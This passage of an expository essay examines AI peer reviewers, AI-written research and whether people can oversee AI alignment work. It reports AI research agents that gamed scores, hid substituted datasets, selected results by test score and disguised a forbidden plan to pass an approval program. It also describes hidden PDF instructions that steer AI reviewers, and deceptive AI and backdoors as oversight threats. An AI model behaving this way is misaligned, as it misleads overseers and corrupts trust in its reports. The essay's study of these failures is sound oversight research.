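False positives were below 10% for most systems but were concentrated in mathematics. The judges rejected 30% of the mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. An editor should therefore be more sceptical of an AI review that reports a wrong equation than of one that reports a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

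Misreported citations were the hardest errors to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. A single model can't open the cited paper, so it has to rely on what it learned about the literature in training. Several systems found nearly 60% of these errors in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better and more of the errors involved well-known methods. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did, while Skepthical's design requires it to. Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors, mainly because it had not selected the relevant sentence to check.

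### Comparison with human reviewers

These results can't be compared directly with the 29% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, because no human reviewers took the AI test and the two tests differ too much. The *BMJ* planted flaws in the design, analysis and interpretation of clinical trials. Zubeldia and colleagues counted typos and mismatched numbers as errors, and left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and lack of novelty because these are hard to score objectively. In their longer prompts, they also told the AI systems to look for exactly the four types of error in the test, while the *BMJ* reviewers had to assess a whole paper in about two hours.

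In one small comparison, Nihar Shah's team gave GPT-4 the same three flawed versions of a conference paper that it had given human reviewers. At most seven of the 79 human reviews had questioned the errors. According to slides from NeurIPS, GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another after further prompting and never found the third. This suggests that even an old model could notice something most reviewers missed, but three errors in one paper are far too few to establish a general advantage.

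### Harder errors and inflated scores

For FLAWS, a benchmark from November 2025, Xi and colleagues made 713 flawed versions of papers from ICML 2025. They planted an error in each that invalidated one of the paper's main claims, and filtered out errors that were too obvious. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%.

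Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested how AI reviewers score papers and how many errors they find. The audit used two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models saw only the text, they gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2, and half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. Scores rose further when the models also saw the figures.

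The two models found only 12.1% of 145 planted errors. Telling them to compare the abstract, results, tables and figures with each other raised this to 22.2%. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but the effect of the instruction fits the earlier result that a reviewer's prompt can matter a great deal.

Alharbi also put prestigious affiliations on some copies of the papers and invented, modest-sounding ones on others. Neither changed the scores or the detection rate, whereas human reviewers at WSDM 2017 favoured prestigious institutions. This is only weak evidence that AI reviewers are fairer. The model gave nearly every paper about 7, which left little room for bias to affect the scores, and earlier studies of other models found a bias towards well-known affiliations.

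### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting an error in a paper often creates an inconsistency that can help a reviewer find it. In one of the astrophysics papers, the edit changed "expanding phase" to "contracting phase" in a single sentence, while the rest of the paper still said "expanding". An author who has misunderstood something will usually make the same mistake throughout the paper.

An AI reviewer might notice a planted error because the passage reads awkwardly, without understanding the science. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI papers and had people assess 50 of them. The readers thought 34% of these did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

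Testing a system on natural errors avoids this problem, but people can't tell how many errors it missed unless they find those errors themselves. They can still measure its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, by checking each report.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for naturally occurring errors in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *TMLR*. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and a second tried to remove false positives. The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

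To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 mistakes the system reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To estimate how many mistakes it misses, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If both figures hold for all 2,500 papers, about 3.9 of the average 4.66 mistakes reported per paper are real (4.66 × 0.832), and the average paper contains about 6.5 (3.9 / 0.6). The second estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established. The precision figure also has limits, because all 60 papers had at least one report of a potentially serious mistake, and the checkers could read the system's argument before deciding.

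Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but human reviewers considered 86 of them potentially serious. In one ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, a proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that does not exist for the kind of policy it considered. This mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results, and the conference's reviewers had accepted the paper.

The number of reported mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices can't fully explain this, since the NeurIPS figure also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper. But newer papers may contain more equations and numbers per page, which would give authors more chances to make a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues also don't report precision by year, so false positives could account for some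 of the rise.

### Why past human scores are a poor test

Many developers evaluate an AI reviewer by how well it predicts human reviewers' scores. This rewards the AI for repeating the human reviewers' oversights, and if it gives a paper a low score because of a fatal flaw they all missed, its score counts as wrong.

Human scores are also too noisy to identify the best systems. At NeurIPS in 2014, only about 29% of the variation in individual scores reflected quality that other reviewers also saw. A perfect judge of that shared quality would have a correlation of √0.29, or about 0.54, with one reviewer's scores. A system could achieve a higher correlation by learning the reviewer's prejudices.

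In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) describe a system whose training partly rewarded it for matching human scores. It had the best average rating in their comparison of AI reviewers, and people preferred its reviews on three of four aspects of quality. But it found only 27% of planted logical errors, and the best competing system found 21%. Good agreement with human scores doesn't show that a system checked anything, though poor agreement can still be informative, as when Alharbi's models failed to separate clear rejections from clear acceptances.

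Asking people to rate the reviews has its own problems. In a randomised trial described in the NeurIPS slides, researchers rated ordinary reviews 3.73 out of 7 on average, but 4.29 when the reviews were padded with useless repetition. Authors also preferred reviews that were positive about their papers.

### AI feedback and AI reviews at conferences

The first large experiment with AI help in reviewing was at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that read a reviewer's finished report and privately suggested improvements (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It mostly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. It could also point to parts of the submission that answered a reviewer's question, or flag unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore its suggestions.

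The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. But these pairs came only from cases where the reviewer had followed most of the suggestions, so they don't show the average effect of feedback.

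The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers' average scores did not change significantly either. The experiment shows that AI feedback can make reviews clearer, but it did not test whether reviewers found more errors.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that all 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. They included no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

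In a test with 783 planted errors, the system found 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for the same kind of model with a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (44.8%). The stage that examined significance had found 53.3% of those errors, so the final reviews did not clearly identify some problems that the system had detected.

The conference also collected 5,834 survey responses, in which respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it overlooked something a human would probably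 have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey probably makes the AI reviews look better than they are. People chose whether to respond, and authors, who were more favourable than committee members, may have liked a review that could not recommend rejecting their paper. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but the experiment with padded reviews suggests that length may have raised the ratings. The test with planted errors is better evidence that the system can find real problems.

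Conferences can also offer AI feedback before submission, when a false positive wastes some of the authors' time but can't influence a decision. ICML did this in 2026 with a system that uses Google's Gemini models.

### Reviewers who use AI against the rules

Many reviewers use language models whether or not a conference provides them. ICLR allowed this in 2026 but required reviewers to disclose it. ICML banned language models only for reviewers who had asked for the ban or were willing to review with or without it.

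*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML caught some of the reviewers who broke the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF that a person would not see but a language model would read. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. A person also checked every case.

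The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review for the conference because they had submitted papers to it.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the share among reviewers under the ban was higher. The method caught only careless users, who gave the whole PDF to a model and copied its answer without removing the phrases. Even then, some models did not follow the instruction. Many more violations probably went undetected, since 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted breaking it. The reviews that ICML caught were not necessarily bad, but editors could not know that they were reading a model's judgment instead of an independent expert's.

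### Shared blind spots

Extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same model. Suppose three reviewers each have a 36% chance of missing a given error, the rate for AAAI's system in its test. If they work independently, all three will miss it about 5% of the time (0.36³). If they all rely on the same model and it always misses the same errors, all three will miss the error 36% of the time. The editor would see three reports that agree and might be more confident than one report would justify.

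Different AI systems can catch errors that others miss. In the astrophysics test, whether Skepthical found a numerical error had almost no correlation (0.04) with whether Claude Code found it using the long prompt. Skepthical missed 20% of these errors and Claude Code missed 8.9%, so if their misses were independent, the two together would miss only about 2%. Systems that shared a prompt overlapped more in the errors they found. All current systems may also miss some of the same problems, such as the omissions that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test.

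Authors can exploit an AI reviewer that many people use by revising a paper until the model produces no more objections, whether or not they have fixed the underlying problem. They could also use ICML's trick dishonestly by hiding an instruction to praise the paper. Teo and colleagues found that AI reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation in submissions. If all of a paper's reviewers use the same model, one hidden instruction could influence every review.

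## Research written by AI systems

By 2025 a few AI systems could take a broad topic, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, and produce a finished manuscript. Most worked on machine learning, where the experiments run on computers. Reviewers have accepted some of these papers, but they usually see only the manuscript and not the many decisions that led to it.

### A test at an ICLR workshop

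In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company's researchers chose the topic and picked the three best papers the system had produced, but did not edit them. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

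One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It described a failed attempt to improve how neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and the workshop encouraged such negative results. The other two papers fell short. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the organisers confirmed that they would probably have accepted the first paper, but they never made a final decision because Sakana had promised to withdraw any successful paper.

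The workshop was fairly easy to get into. Sakana says that workshops like this one accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. If each of the three papers had an independent 65% chance, at least one would get in 96% of the time (1 − 0.35³). One acceptance in three is below the workshop average, even though people had already discarded the system's weaker papers.

Sakana's researchers also reviewed the three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. They found citation errors that they called embarrassing. For example, the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it.

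Other AI-written papers passed review the same year, with more human help. R&D World (2025) notes that the company Autoscience announced acceptances for its system, Carl, shortly before Sakana announced its own. According to Sakana, people had written the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited the citations, and the reviewers had on average recommended rejection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists a more impressive case, in which the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted a paper by a system called Zochi. Human experts have to check Zochi's work at three points before it can continue.

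### How two AI systems ran their experiments

Luo and colleagues examined the decisions that two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, made in producing their manuscripts. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and the right answer was "accept" or "reject" depending on a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The systems had to develop a method for predicting the answers and write a paper about it.

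The first experiment tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks, which make a method look better. They could choose four of 20 datasets, whose names revealed nothing about their difficulty. When The AI Scientist-v2 saw the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

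In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues checked for cheating with the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs.

It had used only part of the data or made up new datasets, rather than training on the test answers, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The reason recorded in its logs for one of the substitutions was faster training or prototyping. A reviewer would have seen an excellent result on a named benchmark, with no way to know that such a score was impossible.

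Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two accuracy measures, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When one measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

### Selecting the best test score

Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one set of data, compare versions of it on a second (the validation set) and use a third (the test set) only once, for the final score. If they instead choose the version with the highest test score, luck will usually have inflated that score. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 1,000 questions. The best of the 20 will score nearly 73% on average, so a paper that reports only that version will overstate its accuracy by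 almost three points.

To find out whether the systems chose experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

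| Candidate the system chose | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist-v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence which experiment they chose as the best, and the effect was much stronger in The AI Scientist-v2. This happened because the component that makes the choice can see the test results. People do the same thing when they try several analyses and report the one that worked. The study had no human comparison group, but an AI system can try far more versions than a person can, so it has more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

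These 2025 systems ran on models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The problem of detecting such faults is less dated.

### Judging from the paper, or from the logs as well

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a judge could detect the four faults they had looked for. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They gave the judge, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with the system's code and a log of everything the system had done.

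| Correct verdicts | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Using test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing accuracy measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the judge did little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. When it also had the logs and code, its detection rate rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

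The judge still raises too many false alarms for a conference to act on its results without further checks. If 10 of 100 papers had a given fault, it would catch about eight of them and also flag 27 of the 90 papers without the fault. The experiment may also make detection look easier than it is. The two systems rarely or never produced some of the faults, so the researchers inserted these by hand and edited the logs to match, which could have left clues. A newer model or a human expert might do better with the same material, but neither can detect a discarded experiment by reading a paper that does not mention it.

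Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. Similar access helped at *Anaesthesia*, where Carlisle found far more false data once he had spreadsheets of patient data. The requirement should be easier to meet for AI systems than for people, since software can record every experiment it runs and few human researchers do. The record helps only if it is complete, though, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that doesn't appear in the logs.

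### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Another way to judge AI research is to decide in advance how to score the result, then measure it directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (Anthropic, August 2026), describes a large test of this approach. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), revealing private information and following malicious instructions hidden in a document.

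For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could see one another's results. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and it could not change the paper once the result was known. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, without showing the agents the test questions.

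The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raised a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 0 overall, although the ordinary average is 50%.

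They managed this for all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. They also tested the trained models with Petri, a system in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the conversations and judged the results, so any blind spot of that model would affect the whole audit.

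### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method and were paid $150 an hour. Their ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the best automated method scored higher than the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human method, and each cost about $4 an hour.

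The contest favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it, as in the example of the 20 versions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result shows that many attempts with feedback can beat one expert's untested proposal, but it doesn't establish that the agents had better ideas.

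In a second experiment, the agents began 30 runs with one of the human ideas, which they could later abandon. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point. For these tasks, at least, initial guidance from an experienced researcher made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. Only one of the 39, a re-run, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none of the 39 was among the methods reported.

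The true rate may be higher, because the 2.4% counts only the cases that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 noticed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

### What a fixed score leaves out

With a fixed score, people don't have to follow the reasoning behind 1,601 methods. They can concentrate on whether the benchmarks measure the right behaviour and whether an agent could have raised the score in some other way. A persuasive write-up might help with a reviewer, but it doesn't help a method that fails the test. Computer-checked mathematics has a similar advantage, since experts can read a theorem's statement instead of its proof.

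A benchmark covers only the situations that someone thought to include, so people have to anticipate the shortcuts a model could take. For example, a model that refused every request would never make an unsupported claim, so a hallucination benchmark also has to check that the answers are useful. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand.

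Their check for side effects used a fixed rule that probably missed real damage to the models' ability to follow instructions. They rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points before it counted. All ten winning methods passed, even though the scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If training had no real effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand.

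The improvements may have other drawbacks that Chen and colleagues did not measure. They did not test most other abilities, or whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with no score to improve.

A check also loses some of its value once a system optimises for it. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the 72% of the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but it was not one here because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score.

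The score also doesn't measure originality. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same known approach. That hardly matters to someone who wants a less sycophantic model, but a conference reviewer would have to judge originality separately. Much alignment research also has no agreed score, so people must again judge it by reading it.

### Invented citations in accepted papers

Reading the work takes time, and there is evidence that reviewers already skip some simple checks, such as whether the cited papers exist. Language models sometimes invent references. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding them, searched 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, about 1% of those it checked, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

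*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two references that are probably invented, which is higher than GPTZero's figure. Differences in method may explain much of the gap, because the study also counts real titles with substantially wrong author lists and includes likely cases, while GPTZero's are confirmed. It found such references in award-winning papers too.

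Invented references also appear in papers outside NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 affected papers at ACL conferences, with a sharp rise in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identifies 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

Software that looks for invented references produces many false positives, so these counts depend on careful checking. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examines 939 references in AI survey papers that an automated search had failed to match. The software had misread the text of nearly 79% of them, and 16% had broken links. Only 5% seemed not to exist.

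An invented reference shows that no author looked up that source, which is a reason to wonder what else they left unchecked, though it doesn't show that the paper's results are wrong. Reviewers can be excused for missing it, because looking up 50 references at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, nearly as long as the *BMJ* reviewers spent on a whole paper. Software can do most of this checking. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that it costs about four cents per paper, so a conference could scan 5,290 papers for just over $200.

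### arXiv's limit on submissions

The number of papers is also growing faster than the number of people available to assess them. Researchers in many fields post their work on arXiv, the largest preprint server, before or instead of submitting it to a journal. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper is a genuine contribution to research, but do not review it in depth. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

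In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) attributes part of the increase to AI tools and announces that, from 1 October, each person may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. arXiv previously left such limits to individual moderators, who could recognise an implausible rate of work when people wrote everything themselves. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what a reasonable rate is for authors who use AI.

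The limit is aimed at a relatively small group of authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said they were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv had also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several articles.

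Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. One month is a short trial, and submissions might have risen even more without the per-author limit, so the rise doesn't show that the limit failed. But such a limit can't do much about growth that comes from many people each submitting one or two papers.

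Submitting many papers also makes reviewers' mistakes easier to exploit. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 15% of weak papers. Someone who writes two weak papers a year will usually get neither published, but someone who uses AI to write 100 can expect about 15 acceptances without improving any of them. Luo and colleagues worry that the first acceptances of AI-written papers will encourage unscrupulous researchers to do this.

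### Why good writing no longer helps a judge

A reviewer with two hours to decide how much to trust a paper used to get some guidance from the writing. Clear prose, consistent terminology and a well-organised account of earlier work took effort and some knowledge of the field. Authors who took care with them were probably somewhat more likely to have taken care with their experiments. The writing was never a reliable sign, as Schön's well-written but fraudulent papers show, and judging by it was unfair to careful researchers who wrote poorly in English.

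Suppose that 50 of 100 papers are careful work, and that 40 of the careful papers and 20 of the careless ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a two in three chance of being careful. If language models raise both numbers to 48, the chance falls to one in two, the same as for a paper picked at random. The quality of the writing then no longer helps reviewers identify careful work, even though the research is no worse.

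Singh (2025) similarly argues that presentation is no longer the clue to a paper's quality that it once was on arXiv. Reviewers who keep relying on it could be misled, which would do more harm than just losing the clue. The NeurIPS chairs suspected that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and even a careless paper can now be written clearly with almost no effort.

Reviewers can look for other signs of care, such as references that exist, code that runs and a complete log of the experiments. Some of these signs will also become less informative as tools improve. For example, an author can run a reference checker before submitting and replace every invented citation with a real paper that may not support the claim. A person or an AI reviewer still has to read the source to find out whether it does.

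## Can people oversee alignment research done by AI?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI companies expect to leave much of it to AI systems. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the companies have in effect admitted that once AI can improve itself, AI will also have to do the safety work, because people would fall too far behind. People would then have to judge research they did not do, on a subject where a mistake could be catastrophic. Researchers disagree about whether this can work, partly because they disagree about how well scientists have judged scientific results so far.

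### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposes building an AI system good enough to speed up alignment research, rather than expecting people to solve alignment once and for all. People would concentrate on checking the system's work and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

This saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than producing it. The NeurIPS experiment was just one of his examples. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play well, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can judge an employee's work in much less time than the work takes. Most computer scientists also believe that problems in a large class called NP have solutions that are quick to check but can be very slow to find.

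Some of these examples are weak evidence about alignment. A scoreboard makes it easy to tell who won a football match. NP problems are by definition ones whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so they can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Leike's example of dietary supplements may be closer to alignment research, because buyers can't test what a pill contains, and many products don't contain what their makers promise.

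Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, it would be a problem for human researchers too. Someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently. So anyone who expects people to solve alignment themselves assumes that people can recognise a good solution.

A good human proposal may be easier to recognise than a good AI proposal. A human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but its author has probably not tried thousands of versions to find the one that reviewers like best. Leike's argument shows that any plan needs some ability to evaluate alignment research, but not that people's current ability would be enough for research by AI.

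He named exceptions himself. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive may be another exception. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training, for instance, can plant a hidden behaviour in an AI model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would miss it in the training code.

Leike was also unsure how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it without feedback from the real world. Programmers usually find out whether code works by running it. If an AI system may have hidden something dangerous in the code, they have to review it before running it, and it might be easier to write the program from scratch.

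### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

Leike had published an earlier version of his plan in 2022, and it led to a long exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. One of them, John Wentworth, objected that selecting alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines optimise for it.

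Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are right. Reviewers approve nine of those ten and 5% of the wrong ones, so they approve about 59 proposals, of which 15% are right. Now suppose that training on their approval teaches the system to write more convincingly without making it right more often, and reviewers now approve half of the wrong proposals. The approval rate rises from 6% to 50%, which might look like progress, but fewer than 2% of the approved proposals are right.

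Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise many good ideas that they could not have come up with. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to evaluate than others. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. But he expected good work to quickly become the easier option if the review is long and well-informed critics look for flaws.

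Wentworth answered that of all the possible ten-page documents a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction are good, because being right is an extra and very demanding condition. Christiano pointed out that the same argument would imply that nearly all persuasive proposals written by people are worthless, which is false. Wentworth thought people have an advantage because they can observe their own reasoning and judge whether to trust it. An AI system may reason so differently from people that it would find it easier to invent an argument for human readers than to reason that way itself.

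The counting argument seemed to imply that a reviewer's skill makes no difference until it is almost perfect, which Christiano found obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

Christiano is more convincing on this point. What a system writes depends on what its training makes easy, so we can learn little about which misleading documents it will write from how many could exist. But Wentworth's basic worry is sound, and the experiment with padded reviews showed that an author can win approval without improving the work.

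Another participant in the exchange worried that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments, citing cryptography as an example. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher has to withstand. Christiano still thought it easier to recognise a good cipher, or a successful attack, than to invent one. Both can be right, since experts may now evaluate ciphers quickly because their field spent decades learning what to look for. Alignment is a young field and has had less time to learn this.

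Leike doubted that people unaided could reject every bad proposal, but was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistance would find proposals easier to evaluate than to produce. He also noted that wrongly approving a bad proposal is much worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because an AI system can always write more. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, a reviewer who approves ten good ones and no bad ones is more useful than one who approves 90 good ones and 90 bad ones.

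### Easier does not mean easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) suggested that he and Christiano disagree about how easy it generally is to check a solution. He thinks most of the things in his house are bad in ways that he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly positioned chair and screen can cause neck pain hours later, and even then the cause isn't obvious. If people don't know what to look for in a chair, he argues, they will also overlook important flaws in alignment research.

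One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that it attacks the wrong claim, because Leike and Christiano only need evaluation to be easier than production. A buyer may miss a chair's faults and still do much better by choosing one in a shop than by building one. Wentworth replied that a single property people can't check, such as whether an AI system is strategically deceiving them, is enough to block the plan if their survival depends on it.

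Safety requires more than checking a safety argument being easier than producing one. If producing a sound argument takes ten years and checking one takes five, people will still have trouble keeping up with an AI system that writes one every week.

People may also overestimate how well they evaluate research, because they remember the bad papers they rejected. Spotting a bad paper is a different skill from distinguishing a good paper from an excellent one. The NeurIPS committees agreed much more often than chance on which papers to accept, but barely more often than chance on which deserved a talk.

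Suppose 60 of 100 alignment methods are obviously bad, 35 are plausible but flawed and five are sound. Reviewers who reject all 60 bad ones raise the share of sound methods from 5% to only 12.5%. This could be good enough early on, when AI systems can follow up all 40 remaining methods in parallel and a mistake wastes only computing time, but not when a company has to choose one method and rely on it.

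### Carlsmith on research that people can test

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that alignment research is too varied for a single answer. He sorted research into three broad kinds according to how people can judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
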